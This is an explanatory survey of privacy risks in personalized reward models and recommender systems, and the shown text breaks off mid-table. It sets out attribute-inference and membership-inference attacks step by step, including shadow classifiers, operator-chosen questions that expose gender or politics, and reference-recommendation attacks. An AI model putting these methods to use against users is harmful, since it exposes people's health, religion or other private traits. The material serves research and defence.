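# Privacy leakage when reward models condition on user characteristics

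## How does a reward model come to depend on who the user is?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is high if people would tend to like the answer and low if they would not. Chatbot developers use it to train a language model, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several answers from the language model. A standard reward model uses only the prompt and the answer. A user-conditioned reward model also uses information about the person, which may be a stated profile, a list of numbers fitted to past choices, or a short written description. Such a model may reveal traits the person never meant to disclose, such as health, religion or politics, and it may reveal whose choices it was trained on.

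### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two answers to it, and a label saying which answer a person preferred. Write x for the prompt, a for an answer and r(x, a) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability of choice:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a label exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with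 Variational Preference Learning*.

The language model that writes the answers is the policy, π. Its developer wants answers that score high, but does not want the policy to drift far from the reference policy π₀, which is the language model as it was before preference training. Training therefore maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drift. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, set out the known solution to this problem, which in slightly different notation is:

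π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(η · r(x, a))

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt x, and π₀(a | x) is the same probability under the reference policy. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the omitted constant depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. η is one divided by the weight of the penalty, and it sets how strongly the scores move the policy away from the reference policy.

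The formula can also be inverted, so anyone who can compare π with π₀ can work out r, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. In the ideal case, then, a policy contains the information in its reward model, and keeping the reward model secret gives only limited protection.

### Where a single score fails

Suppose 100 people compare a detailed answer with a concise one, and 70 always choose the detailed answer while 30 always choose the concise one. Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model, fitted freely to such data, reproduces the vote share. It therefore assigns the detailed answer a 0.7 chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score about 0.85 higher than the concise answer's. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often and η is 5, the trained policy gives the detailed answer 98.6% of the time, so the 30 people who prefer the concise answer almost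 never get it. If the groups had been equal in size, both answers would have received the same score, and the model would have learned nothing from the labels.

Poddar and colleagues tested this with two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest answer. They kept only the comparisons where the two could disagree. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 49.8% of the choices, no better than chance. Their method, which first infers something about the user, predicted 74.8%.

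Experimenters can choose how much simulated users disagree. Evidence about real people comes largely from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider. In the representative US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the roughly four models offered.

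PRISM also illustrates what a personalized preference dataset holds. It links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile with the participant's age, gender, education, marital status, ethnicity, religion, country and self-written statement of values. Many of the conversations are about abortion, gender identity or faith, because the researchers asked participants to raise topics that mattered to them or that divided their communities. Kirk and colleagues removed direct identifiers and forbid users of the data to identify anyone, but they warn that privacy risks remain. A second dataset, Community Alignment, covers about 15,000 people in five countries and, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), records political stance as well as demographics.

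### Ways of conditioning on the user

The simplest method is to write the user's traits into the prompt, since any reward model already takes the whole prompt as input. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary, publicly available reward model scored identical answers under two versions of each prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute. Answers that a language model had written for the "white" version scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, but only by 0.153. Training methods that compare answers to the same prompt cancel out a constant bonus for one group, but not the gap between these two figures, which pushes the policy to tailor its answers to the group named in the prompt.

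This kind of tailoring may not match what the group thinks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 language models as judges, which rate text directly and so do much the same job as a reward model. Each judge was given a gender, age, race or education level, and its ratings were compared with those of real raters from that group. The profile moved the ratings toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. In one example, a judge with a "woman" profile put a probability of 0.84 on "not offensive at all", but only two of the four women who had rated the comment chose that option. This still matters for privacy, because an observer can use the shifted ratings to infer which profile was in the prompt, however badly those ratings represent the person.

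Li and colleagues' method, Personalized-RLHF (P-RLHF), uses more than stated traits. It keeps a table with one embedding, a list of numbers, for each known user. The embedding for user i is e₀ + oᵢ, where e₀ represents what all users share and oᵢ is that user's own offset. A new user's embedding is e₀ alone. The system looks up the embedding by the user's identifier, joins it to the prompt, and adds any text the user has supplied about themselves. Training adjusts the table and the language model together, so the numbers take whatever values help predict the user's choices, without anyone assigning them a meaning.

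P-RLHF can train the policy directly, leaving the reward implicit. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with an explicit reward model, and some cruder alternatives. One puts the bare user identifier in the prompt. Another trains a separate reward model for each person, which makes the whole model a record of that person. A third retrieves the three most relevant of the person's past comparisons and adds them to the prompt, along with the original questions.

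Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, needs neither an identifier nor a profile. It works from a handful of comparisons that one person has labelled:

1. An encoder network reads the comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a user vector z, a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly.
2. The system draws a value of z from that distribution.
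3. A second network scores each new answer given z.

Training favours correct predictions of the person's choices and penalises distributions of z that stray far from a fixed starting distribution. The penalty limits how much information z can carry. Poddar and colleagues compare using the system in a chatbot to a survey in which each user answers two to eight questions. When they plotted the vectors from their two simulated users, the points formed separate clusters. They also had the system choose the comparisons that would reveal most about z, which halved the number it needed in simulated control tasks. An operator who wanted to profile people quickly could use the same procedure.

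LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replaces the encoder with simple arithmetic. The score for user u is

r_u(x, a) = e(x, a) · V · w_u

An existing reward model represents a prompt x and answer a as a list of numbers, e(x, a), with 4,096 entries in the experiments. The shared basis V is a matrix with a few columns, each a direction of possible reward. The weights w_u measure how much user u cares about each direction, and in LoRe they are never negative and add up to one. Suppose there are two directions, which happen to track detail and warmth. One answer scores 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, and another scores 0.5 and 2. For a user with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the answers' rewards are 1.9 and 0.65, so this user prefers the first. For a user with weights 0.2 and 0.8, they are 1.2 and 1.7, so this user prefers the second. To serve a new user, the system keeps V fixed and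 fits only the weights, which a few comparisons can determine.

Bose and colleagues took this structure from collaborative ranking, which recommender systems use to fill in a large table of users and items from a few known entries. Collaborative ranking also represents each user as a short list of weights on shared factors, so attacks on recommenders have a natural counterpart here. It is unclear how much the fitted weights capture about real people. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found no reliable gain from the weights on PRISM or Community Alignment, and reported that a bug affected LoRe's published accuracy figures. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that swapping users' parameters barely changed which texts several such methods selected.

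The last approach also describes the user in words, but a language model writes the description. *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), in which a language model reads a person's past conversations and choices and writes a summary of fewer than 50 words. The reward model reads this summary along with each new prompt and answer. The two models train together, and the summariser earns a higher training reward when its summary helps the reward model predict the person's next choice. Before this training, the summaries tended to focus on style or generalities. Afterwards, one stated that the user was "interested in information about cat behavior and properties", and not in dogs. On PRISM, where preferences are much harder to identify, PLUS correctly predicted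 62.9% of choices, compared with 59.8% for an ordinary reward model.

A summary also works outside the system that produced it. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the answers GPT-4o wrote when given the summary beat its default answers 72% to 28%. The user can read and correct the summary, but so can any company whose model receives it.

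The methods leave the person's information in different places:

| Method | What stands for the user | Where it sits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | Words such as age or religion | The prompt and any logs of it | Anyone who sees the prompt |
| P-RLHF | An embedding for each identifier, plus optional text | A table that belongs to the trained model | Whoever holds the model, though the embedding is only numbers |
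| VPL | A vector computed from a few comparisons | A stored vector, or the comparisons from which the system can recompute it | Whoever holds the comparisons reads them directly; the vector needs decoding |
| LoRe | A few weights | A small record apart from the shared basis | Whoever holds the record, but its meaning depends on the basis |
| PLUS | A short paragraph | A text store, then the prompt | Anyone who receives it, including the user |

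*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalized reward models generally rely on lasting user identifiers or logs of past interactions. Deleting a person's record does not remove all of their influence on the model, because their choices also helped to shape the parts that all users share: the basis V, VPL's encoder and the PLUS summariser.

### Who might attack, and what they can see

An attacker may attempt attribute inference or membership inference. Attribute inference means working out a person's trait from data or outputs that do not state it, such as concluding from someone's LoRe weights that they are religious. Membership inference means working out whether a particular preference pair, or any pair from a particular person, was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if every contributor to a dataset was a patient at one clinic.

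What an attacker can learn depends on what they can access. The service operator holds the conversations, the user vectors and the shared model, so it hardly needs an attack to read what users have typed. It is an open question what else the operator infers from the conversations and how it uses those inferences.

A partner company that personalizes its own product with user vectors, or a thief who has copied the table of vectors, sees much less. The numbers have no labels, and in some designs they have no fixed meaning. Eldagla and colleagues note that if weights can be positive or negative, one can transform the basis and the weights together without changing any score. This offers little protection, because the same transformation applies to every user. A recipient who knows the religion of a few hundred people in the table can train a classifier on their vectors and use it to predict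 everyone else's.

Someone who queries the shared model submits prompts and answers and receives scores, or sees only text generated by a policy trained on those scores. They may also be able to submit their own comparisons and watch how the scores change. They don't see anyone else's vector, but they can look for signs that the model fits some preference pairs suspiciously well, so membership inference is the natural attack for them.

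An outsider who deals with the user's assistant has the narrowest view. This could be a colleague who receives emails the assistant drafted, or a seller who negotiates with it. They see only personalized output, either a single message or a long series that they can steer with their own questions.

### Which inferences count as a leak

A personalized system that inferred nothing about its users would have no reason to exist. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, separate four channels through which privacy can be lost:

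- Data-access leakage: the system fetches or passes on private information that the task does not call for, as when a shopping agent sends a home address to an outside tool that has no need of it.
- Inferential leakage: the system derives something sensitive that the user never stated, beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect.
- Behavioral leakage: other people can read a private trait off the system's answers, rankings or actions.
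- Compositional leakage: pieces that reveal little alone, such as a calendar entry, an old conversation and a run of recommendations, together show that someone is undergoing medical treatment.

The first two channels mostly concern the operator and the recipient of vectors, and the last two mostly concern the outsider. For a reward model, inferential leakage is hard to separate from the inferences that personalization needs. Personalization has to find out, for example, that a user likes concise answers. If the same vector also encodes the user's religion, that trait may be a by-product that improves no answer, or it may help the model predict the user's preferences. Salha-Galvan and Xu do not offer a test that settles every case, but they treat an inference as more serious when the system keeps it, reuses it in another setting or uses it against the user. They also point out that a formal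 guarantee about training, such as differential privacy, does not cover profiles that the system brings in later.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws inferences about people from their own ChatGPT histories, and had 18 regular users rate 215 of these inferences. They distinguish an inference from a memory, which is a fact the user typed and the system stored. Mean comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that felt intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those that felt both intrusive and surprising. Participants judged 166 inferences correct but rated 23 of these as not useful for the system to know. One agreed with an inference about her planning habits but could not see what use it would be to the system.

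Comfort also depended on who would receive the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third-party tools that act on the user's behalf. The sample was only eighteen people who know AI well and use it often, so these averages are weak evidence about users in general. But the drop is large, and it matters directly for user vectors and summaries, which are easy to pass to others.

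Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this includes data that reveal such a trait only by inference. The case concerned a public declaration in which a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. A user vector from which an operator can compute religion would plausibly be covered too, even if the operator never asked about it, though Article 9 does not list gender or age.

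### How to score an attack

The first baseline for an attribute inference attack is guessing the most common value for every user. If 80% of users share the same value, an attack that is correct for 80% of users does no better than this baseline. A stricter comparison is with an attacker who has the same background knowledge but lacks the vector or the output under attack. Someone who already knows a person's country and age can often guess their religion fairly well, so only the improvement over that guess can be attributed to the reward model.

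Membership attacks usually give each candidate a score, higher for more likely members, without setting the threshold above which a candidate counts as a member. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

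Because the AUC is an average, it can hide the people at greatest risk. An attack that recognises 10% of members with certainty and guesses randomly about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.55, which looks harmless even though those members are fully exposed. Another attack could have the same AUC by doing slightly better than chance on everybody, without identifying anyone with confidence. To tell the two apart, researchers fix a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attack wrongly flags) and report the true-positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags).

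A low false-positive rate matters because members, the people who contributed training data, are often rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, an attack that catches 60% of members at a false-positive rate of 5% flags 600 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about one in nine of the people it flags is a member. An attack that catches 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 100 people correctly and 99 wrongly. It finds fewer members, but about half of the people it flags are members.

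## How have attackers worked out gender, age and other traits from recommender systems?

Recommender systems predict what people will like from what they liked before. Their user vectors closely resemble the ones in reward models, and researchers have attacked recommender systems since at least 2012. In most of these experiments, the researchers play the attacker, using public datasets that record each user's gender or age so they can check every guess.

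### The factorization behind both systems

Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because nobody has rated more than a fraction of the catalogue. Matrix factorization fills the gaps by giving user i a short vector uᵢ and film j a vector vⱼ of the same length, and predicting the rating as their product:

rating of film j by user i ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

If a user's vector is (1.5, 0.5) and a film's is (2, 1), the predicted rating is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Training adjusts the vectors to best reproduce the known ratings, with a penalty on large values.

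The LoRe reward model has the same form. Its weights w_u take the place of the user vector, and an answer's scores on the shared basis take the place of the film vector. Bose and colleagues compute each item's vector from its text because there are too many possible items to store a vector for each. An item here is a prompt together with an answer, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and texts of 2,048 tokens, there are 32,000 to the power of 2,048 possible items.

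*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) makes the link to recommender systems explicit. Its method, PReF, arranges preference labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. The probability that user i prefers the first answer of pair m is σ(λᵢ · φₘ), where σ is the logistic function, λᵢ holds the user's weights and φₘ is the difference between the two answers' scores on the shared directions. This is logistic matrix factorization, which applies a logistic function to the product used in ordinary matrix factorization. Training starts from a singular value decomposition of the label table, a standard way to factorize a matrix.

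An attack that needs only a table of user vectors can run unchanged on a reward model that has one, but it may not reveal any user traits.

### Learning from the people who disclosed

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, describe the usual form of the attack:

1. The attacker collects records of users who have disclosed the trait, which researchers call a shadow dataset. A record may be a set of ratings, a user vector or a list of recommended items.
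2. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the trait from the record.
3. The attacker applies the classifier to users who kept the trait to themselves.

Staying silent is no protection, since the classifier learns from other people's disclosures.

*BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that an attacker can infer gender from ratings alone, even when relatively few users have disclosed their gender. It used MovieLens 1M, a dataset of a million ratings of about 3,700 films by 6,040 people. Of these people, 4,331 are men, so always guessing "male" is right 71.7% of the time. The attacker sees all of each person's ratings, as the service itself would. Logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, identified gender correctly for 80.2% of people.

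In *BlurM(or)e*, Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) rebuilt the experiment without the original code and got 76%. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 raised this to 81%. The leak is real, but a detail of data preparation can halve a nine-point gain over the baseline.

Much of the information about a person's traits comes from which films they rated. One of BlurMe's classifiers used only whether a person had rated each film, not how many stars they gave it. It reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression on the star ratings.

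BlurMe also tried a defence that added invented ratings to each profile, for films typical of the other gender. With 10% more ratings per person, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 2.5%. Strucks and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every answer and be right 97.5% of the time. A successful defence would leave accuracy near the baseline rather than far below it. In their version with rescaled ratings, the extra ratings did roughly that, lowering accuracy from 81% to 70%.

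### A recommender that chooses its questions

New users of a recommender often have to rate a few items before it can help them. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, asked what happens if the operator picks those items to expose a trait. They added one term to the factorization:

rating = uᵢ · vⱼ + zⱼₜ + noise

The bias zⱼₜ measures how much users of type t, such as women, like film j beyond what their individual tastes explain. The system learns these biases from users who disclosed the trait. For a new user, it checks which type's expected ratings are closer to the user's actual ratings.

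Suppose women tend to give one film 4 and men 3. Half the gap, women's rating minus men's, is 0.5 and the midpoint is 3.5, so a rating of 5 contributes 0.5 × (5 − 3.5) = 0.75 towards "woman". Women tend to give a second film 2.8 and men 3.2. Half the gap is −0.2 and the midpoint is 3, so a rating of 2 contributes −0.2 × (2 − 3) = 0.2. The total, 0.95, is positive, so the system guesses that the user is a woman. The full formula also discounts any part of the pattern that an ordinary taste, such as a liking for westerns, could explain.

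For each remaining film, the system calculates the expected confidence of its inference if the user rated that film, then asks about the film with the highest value. A simpler version asks about films in order of the gap between the two types. It did about as well on two of the five tests, gender in MovieLens and politics in a television dataset.

The two right-hand columns below give the AUC when the classifiers were given all of a person's ratings. The second column shows how often an attacker would be right by always guessing the larger group.

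| Dataset and trait | Larger group | AUC, factorization classifier | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 71% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MovieLens, age (18–35 or 36–65) | 57% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Politics-and-TV, gender | 64% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Politics-and-TV, Democrat or Republican | 62% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Flixster, gender | 63% | 0.65 | 0.86 |

With full histories, logistic regression was the most accurate in every comparison. The factorization classifier did better with only a few answers, and with about 20 well-chosen films per person it came reasonably close to static attacks that used the complete data. The prediction error on other films was about the same as when the system asked its questions in random order, so users would see no drop in quality. However, Bhagat and colleagues replayed old data, so they could "ask" a person only about films that person had already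 rated. They did not test live users, who might skip some questions or find the selection odd.

PReF has a similar questioning stage. It picks the comparisons that most reduce its uncertainty about a new user's weights, and needs 10 to 20 of them. A film recommender can only use existing films, but PReF can also generate the two answers so that they differ in exactly the direction being probed. An operator could use the same method to infer a trait by generating pairs of answers that different groups tend to judge differently. Neither work tests this, but it would only require changing the objective.

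### Reading the user vector

A partner company or a thief may have a recommender's user vectors but not the ratings used to produce them. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) tested this case on MovieLens 1M in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. They trained a common type of recommender without access to gender or age, then trained a classifier on the resulting user vectors. It predicted gender correctly for 77.8% of users, against the 71.7% baseline, and placed 44.9% in the right one of seven age brackets, against 34.7% for always choosing the largest bracket. Shortening the vectors from 50 numbers to 10 lowered these figures only to 77.0% and 41.3%. They also used adversarial training to remove the traits from the vectors, a defence discussed later with the others.

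Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on three newer recommenders and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group. Always guessing the largest group scores no better than chance on this measure, which is 50% for two groups and 33% for three. On MovieLens, their attacker scored 70% to 75% for gender and 57% to 62% for age in three groups. On LFM-2B, a dataset of music listening, it scored 62% to 68% for gender but 33% to 34% for age, which is chance. So user vectors do not encode every trait one might expect.

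That null result conflicts with a corollary in Resheff and colleagues' work, which states that any meaningful recommender leaks any user characteristic. The theorem behind the corollary is sound, but it guarantees leakage of a trait only when predictions reduce uncertainty about the user's choice by more than the uncertainty that remains once the trait is known. For example, if 63% of women and 37% of men like a film, in a population with equal numbers of each, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a user likes it, and 0.95 bits remain once the user's gender is known. The theorem then covers only a recommender that supplies more than 0.95 bits, which would have to be right about 99.4% of the time. Real recommenders fall far short of that, so the evidence for leakage has to come from experiments.

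Their second result does not require this condition. Once training has fixed the item vectors, the system computes its predictions from the user vector, so the user vector contains at least as much information about a trait as the predictions do.

### Recommendation lists in 2026

Recent attacks assume less access. An attacker might see someone's recommendations on a shared screen or in a post, without any ratings or vectors. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an attacker each target's 20 recommended items and varies what else the attacker knows. The weakest attacker has only item numbers. A stronger one represents each item by a language embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from text such as the title. The strongest also has other users' viewing histories and trains several recommenders on them. It keeps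 the recommender whose lists best match the real ones and uses it to find 30 more items that resemble the 20 on the target's list.

MovieLens 1M allows a rough comparison between the kinds of access. The ratings row below comes from BlurMe, the vector row from Resheff and colleagues, and the list rows from Zhang and Liu:

| What the attacker has | Gender correct | Age bracket correct (seven brackets) |
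|---|---|---|
| Nothing; guesses the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% |
| The person's ratings | 80.2% | not tested |
| The person's user vector | 77.8% | 44.9% |
| 20 recommended films, as item numbers | 71.0% | 33.6% |
| The same list, plus language embeddings of the films | 73.9% | 41.2% |
| The same list, plus other users' histories | 76.4% | 46.5% |

The experiments used different recommenders and classifiers, so a gap of a point or two between rows means little. As one would expect, ratings reveal the most about gender, and vectors somewhat less. A list of item numbers alone predicts gender no better than always guessing the largest group, though Zhang and Liu, who compare their method with other classifiers, treat all the scenarios as evidence of exposure. The list becomes useful once the attacker knows what the films are, and with enough data about other people it reveals roughly as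 much as the vector.

Out of 1,000 users, guessing "male" every time is right for 717, the attack on vectors for 778 and the attack on ratings for 802. None of the works compares its attack with the guesses of someone who already knows the target's job or home town, which would be a stricter test.

The attacker does not need many users to disclose their traits. Using language embeddings of the films, Zhang and Liu inferred gender with 73.5% accuracy when 10% of users had disclosed theirs and 73.9% when 90% had.

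*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) reports preliminary results from even shorter lists. The recommender stores users, films and traits as points in a graph, and the attacker uses a second, smaller model of the same kind. From five recommended films, the attacker got gender right for 70% of users in a Yahoo dataset and 63% in a small version of MovieLens. With ten films, accuracy was 71% in both. Lists of random films gave only 51% to 53%, so the recommendations clearly reveal something about gender. But Hayder's baseline is a coin toss. If the small MovieLens dataset has about the same share of men as the large one, always answering "male" would do as well as this attack. In the Yahoo data, replacing half of a ten-film list with random films lowered accuracy only from 71% to 68%, so a few revealing recommendations are enough to sustain the attack.

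### When the items are text

Many recommenders now represent items by language embeddings, and companies sometimes pass these to partners, assuming that nobody can read them. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tested whether an outsider can tell which film or book an embedding stands for. Their attacker gathers titles or descriptions from elsewhere, runs them through the same embedding model, and ranks the candidates by how closely their embeddings match the one being identified. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

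With 1,000 films, an attacker who knew only titles scored between 0.95 and 1.00 across six embedding models when the company had included titles in the text it embedded. The attacker still scored 0.70 to 0.82 when the company had embedded plot descriptions without titles and the attacker had separate descriptions written by a language model. The attacker must know which embedding model the company used, but in preliminary tests Beková and Alves could identify it from a set of candidates.

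Once the attacker has identified the items, they can also identify users. If they know a few films that someone has rated, and the ratings, they can search the company's table for the matching row. A small number of films was often enough to find it, and the row contains the person's whole rating history. The attack doesn't infer gender or age, but with the films identified, the attacker could then use the older attacks on ratings to do so. Removing names and titles from the descriptions made the films harder to identify, but it also made the recommendations worse and did little to stop the attacker from identifying users when they had descriptions to work from.

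### What carries over to reward models

The attack on user vectors applies most directly to reward models. Even the handful of weights that LoRe or PReF uses for each user may reveal private traits, since the ten-number vectors of Resheff and colleagues leaked nearly as much about gender as the fifty-number ones.

The weights are based on much less data, though. MovieLens 1M averages 166 ratings per user. In the split of PRISM that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median user had 15 comparisons set aside for testing, and nobody had more than 32. They counted a median of 225 comparisons per user in their sample of Community Alignment, but only after excluding everyone with fewer than 50. Each comparison also carries less information than a rating, because a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit and a choice among five stars up to 2.3.

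People's choices between answers are hard to predict as well. On Community Alignment, the reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from predicted 64% of new choices, and their own method predicted 67%. The improvement came entirely from a direction common to all users. A direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to a random stranger. Individual weights did not improve predictions even for users with more than 200 comparisons. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so about 15 comparisons can reveal a strong preference.

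If a person's weights predict their choices no better than a stranger's do, they probably contain little information about that person's lasting tastes, and a trait classifier would have less to work with than on MovieLens. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, LoRe's weights and basis together fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, so they record something about the particular comparisons each person made, and a train-test gap that large could allow membership inference. Second, systems that choose their comparisons may learn more than these datasets allow. In PReF's trial with real users, personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, although the trial does not show whether answers fitted to somebody else would have won as often.

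Having little data on a user also makes an attacker's conclusions unreliable, and the attacker may not notice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing factorization methods for storing a single estimate of each user's weights without recording how uncertain it is. Weights from five comparisons then look like weights from 500, and a partner company that infers a user's religion from them may be confident in the wrong answer.

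The biggest difference is that chatbot users write their own prompts, whereas MovieLens users all choose from the same few thousand films, and a title such as *Toy Story* reveals nothing private by itself. Beková and Alves's attack would not transfer directly to embedded prompts, because it needs a public catalogue to match against and private prompts have none. But BlurMe's classifier got most of its signal from which films people had rated, and the chatbot equivalent is what people ask about. Someone who compares two answers about fasting while pregnant during Ramadan has probably disclosed a religion and a pregnancy, whichever answer they prefer. An attacker who holds the comparisons can read that in the prompt, without a classifier or a user vector.

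## How have attackers told whether someone's data trained a recommender?

Membership inference shows only that a person's data was in the training set. This is usually harmless for a film site, but it matters when a service is for a sensitive group. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender for treatment plans, where anyone whose data trained it is probably a patient. If the service treats only one illness, such as HIV, membership also reveals the diagnosis.

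An attacker may try to learn whether a recommender trained on a person's whole history or on a single interaction. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this distinction as basic in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*. Almost everyone is a customer of a large pharmacy, so learning that its recommender trained on someone's history reveals little, but learning that it trained on a particular purchase can reveal a treatment. People can also use these methods to check whether a company trained on their own data.

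### The basic attack

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, built the first attack of this kind on recommenders. Their attacker knows the target's past items and sees the items recommended to the target, but no scores. The system gives members personalized recommendations and gives everyone else the most popular items. A member's recommendations should therefore resemble their past items, while a non-member's resemble them only by luck. The attack has four steps:

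1. The attacker factorizes a table of ratings collected elsewhere, which gives every item a vector.
2. The attacker averages the vectors of the target's past items, does the same for the recommended items, and subtracts one average from the other.
3. The attacker builds a shadow recommender, an imitation of the real one, and trains it on some users but not others. Since the attacker knows who its members are, their differences and those of the non-members can train a classifier.
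4. The attacker applies the classifier to the target.

Suppose each film's vector has two numbers, one for action and one for romance. The target has watched films at (5, 1) and (3, 1), which average (4, 1). If the system recommends films at (4, 2) and (3, 2), their average is (3.5, 2), and the difference is (0.5, −1), with a length of about 1.1. If the system instead recommends the popular films at (2, 4) and (1, 3), their average is (1.5, 3.5), and the difference has a length of about 3.5. The classifier learns from the shadow users' data that short differences usually belong to members.

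The attack reached an AUC of 0.998 against two of three recommenders on MovieLens 1M, and 0.871 against the third, a latent factor model, when the shadow recommender used the same algorithm as the target and data from the same source. The latent factor model is the closest of the three to LoRe, and it was the hardest to attack on all three datasets.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up, because the classifier has to tell a personalized list from a list of bestsellers, and every non-member gets the same bestsellers. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that gives each non-member a random tenth of a larger pool of popular items. The defence changes nothing for members, yet on a dataset of Amazon music ratings it cut the AUC against a neural recommender from 0.987 to 0.576. Against the latent factor model, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three datasets. The simplest recommender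 still leaked, with an AUC of 0.812 on the music data. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from recognizing the fallback list that the service shows to non-members.

The 2024 attack by Chi and colleagues uses that fallback and needs no shadow recommender. The attacker opens an empty account, notes the popular items it receives, and counts the target as a member if the target's recommendations are closer to the target's history than to those popular items. In the example above, the personalized list is 1.1 from the history and 2.5 from the popular films, so the attacker counts the target as a member. On two shopping datasets, with five recommenders each, the attack found between 21% and 98% of members without flagging any non-members.

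### When everyone gets personalized recommendations

In *Reference Recommendation Based Membership Inference Attack Against Hybrid-Based Recommender Systems*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that the early experiments treat everyone with a history as a member. A real service has users with long histories whose data it left out of training, for instance because they opted out. Many services also run hybrid recommenders, which use one algorithm for everybody and draw on attributes such as age and occupation as well as past behaviour. Even newcomers then get personalised recommendations, so an attacker can't use an empty account to see what other non-members receive.

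The new attack queries the system twice for each target. One query contains the target's history and attributes, and the other contains only the attributes. The list that comes back from the attributes alone is the reference recommendation, meaning what the system would suggest to someone of that age, gender and occupation. The attacker then computes

ρ = distance(recommendations, history) / distance(recommendations, reference)

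and counts the target as a member if ρ is below 1. The reasoning is that a system follows a history more closely if it trained on it. Suppose the reference list in the film example averages (1.5, 2). Recommendations averaging (3.5, 2) are 1.1 from the history and 2 from the reference, so ρ is 0.56 and the target is a member. Recommendations averaging (2, 2) would give a ρ of about 4.5.

The tests used two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater, on the MovieLens 1M and 100K datasets. For comparison, the 2021 shadow attack ran without knowledge of the data or the algorithm.

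| Recommender and dataset | New attack: users classified correctly | New attack: members found at a 1% false-positive rate | Shadow attack: users classified correctly | Shadow attack: members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
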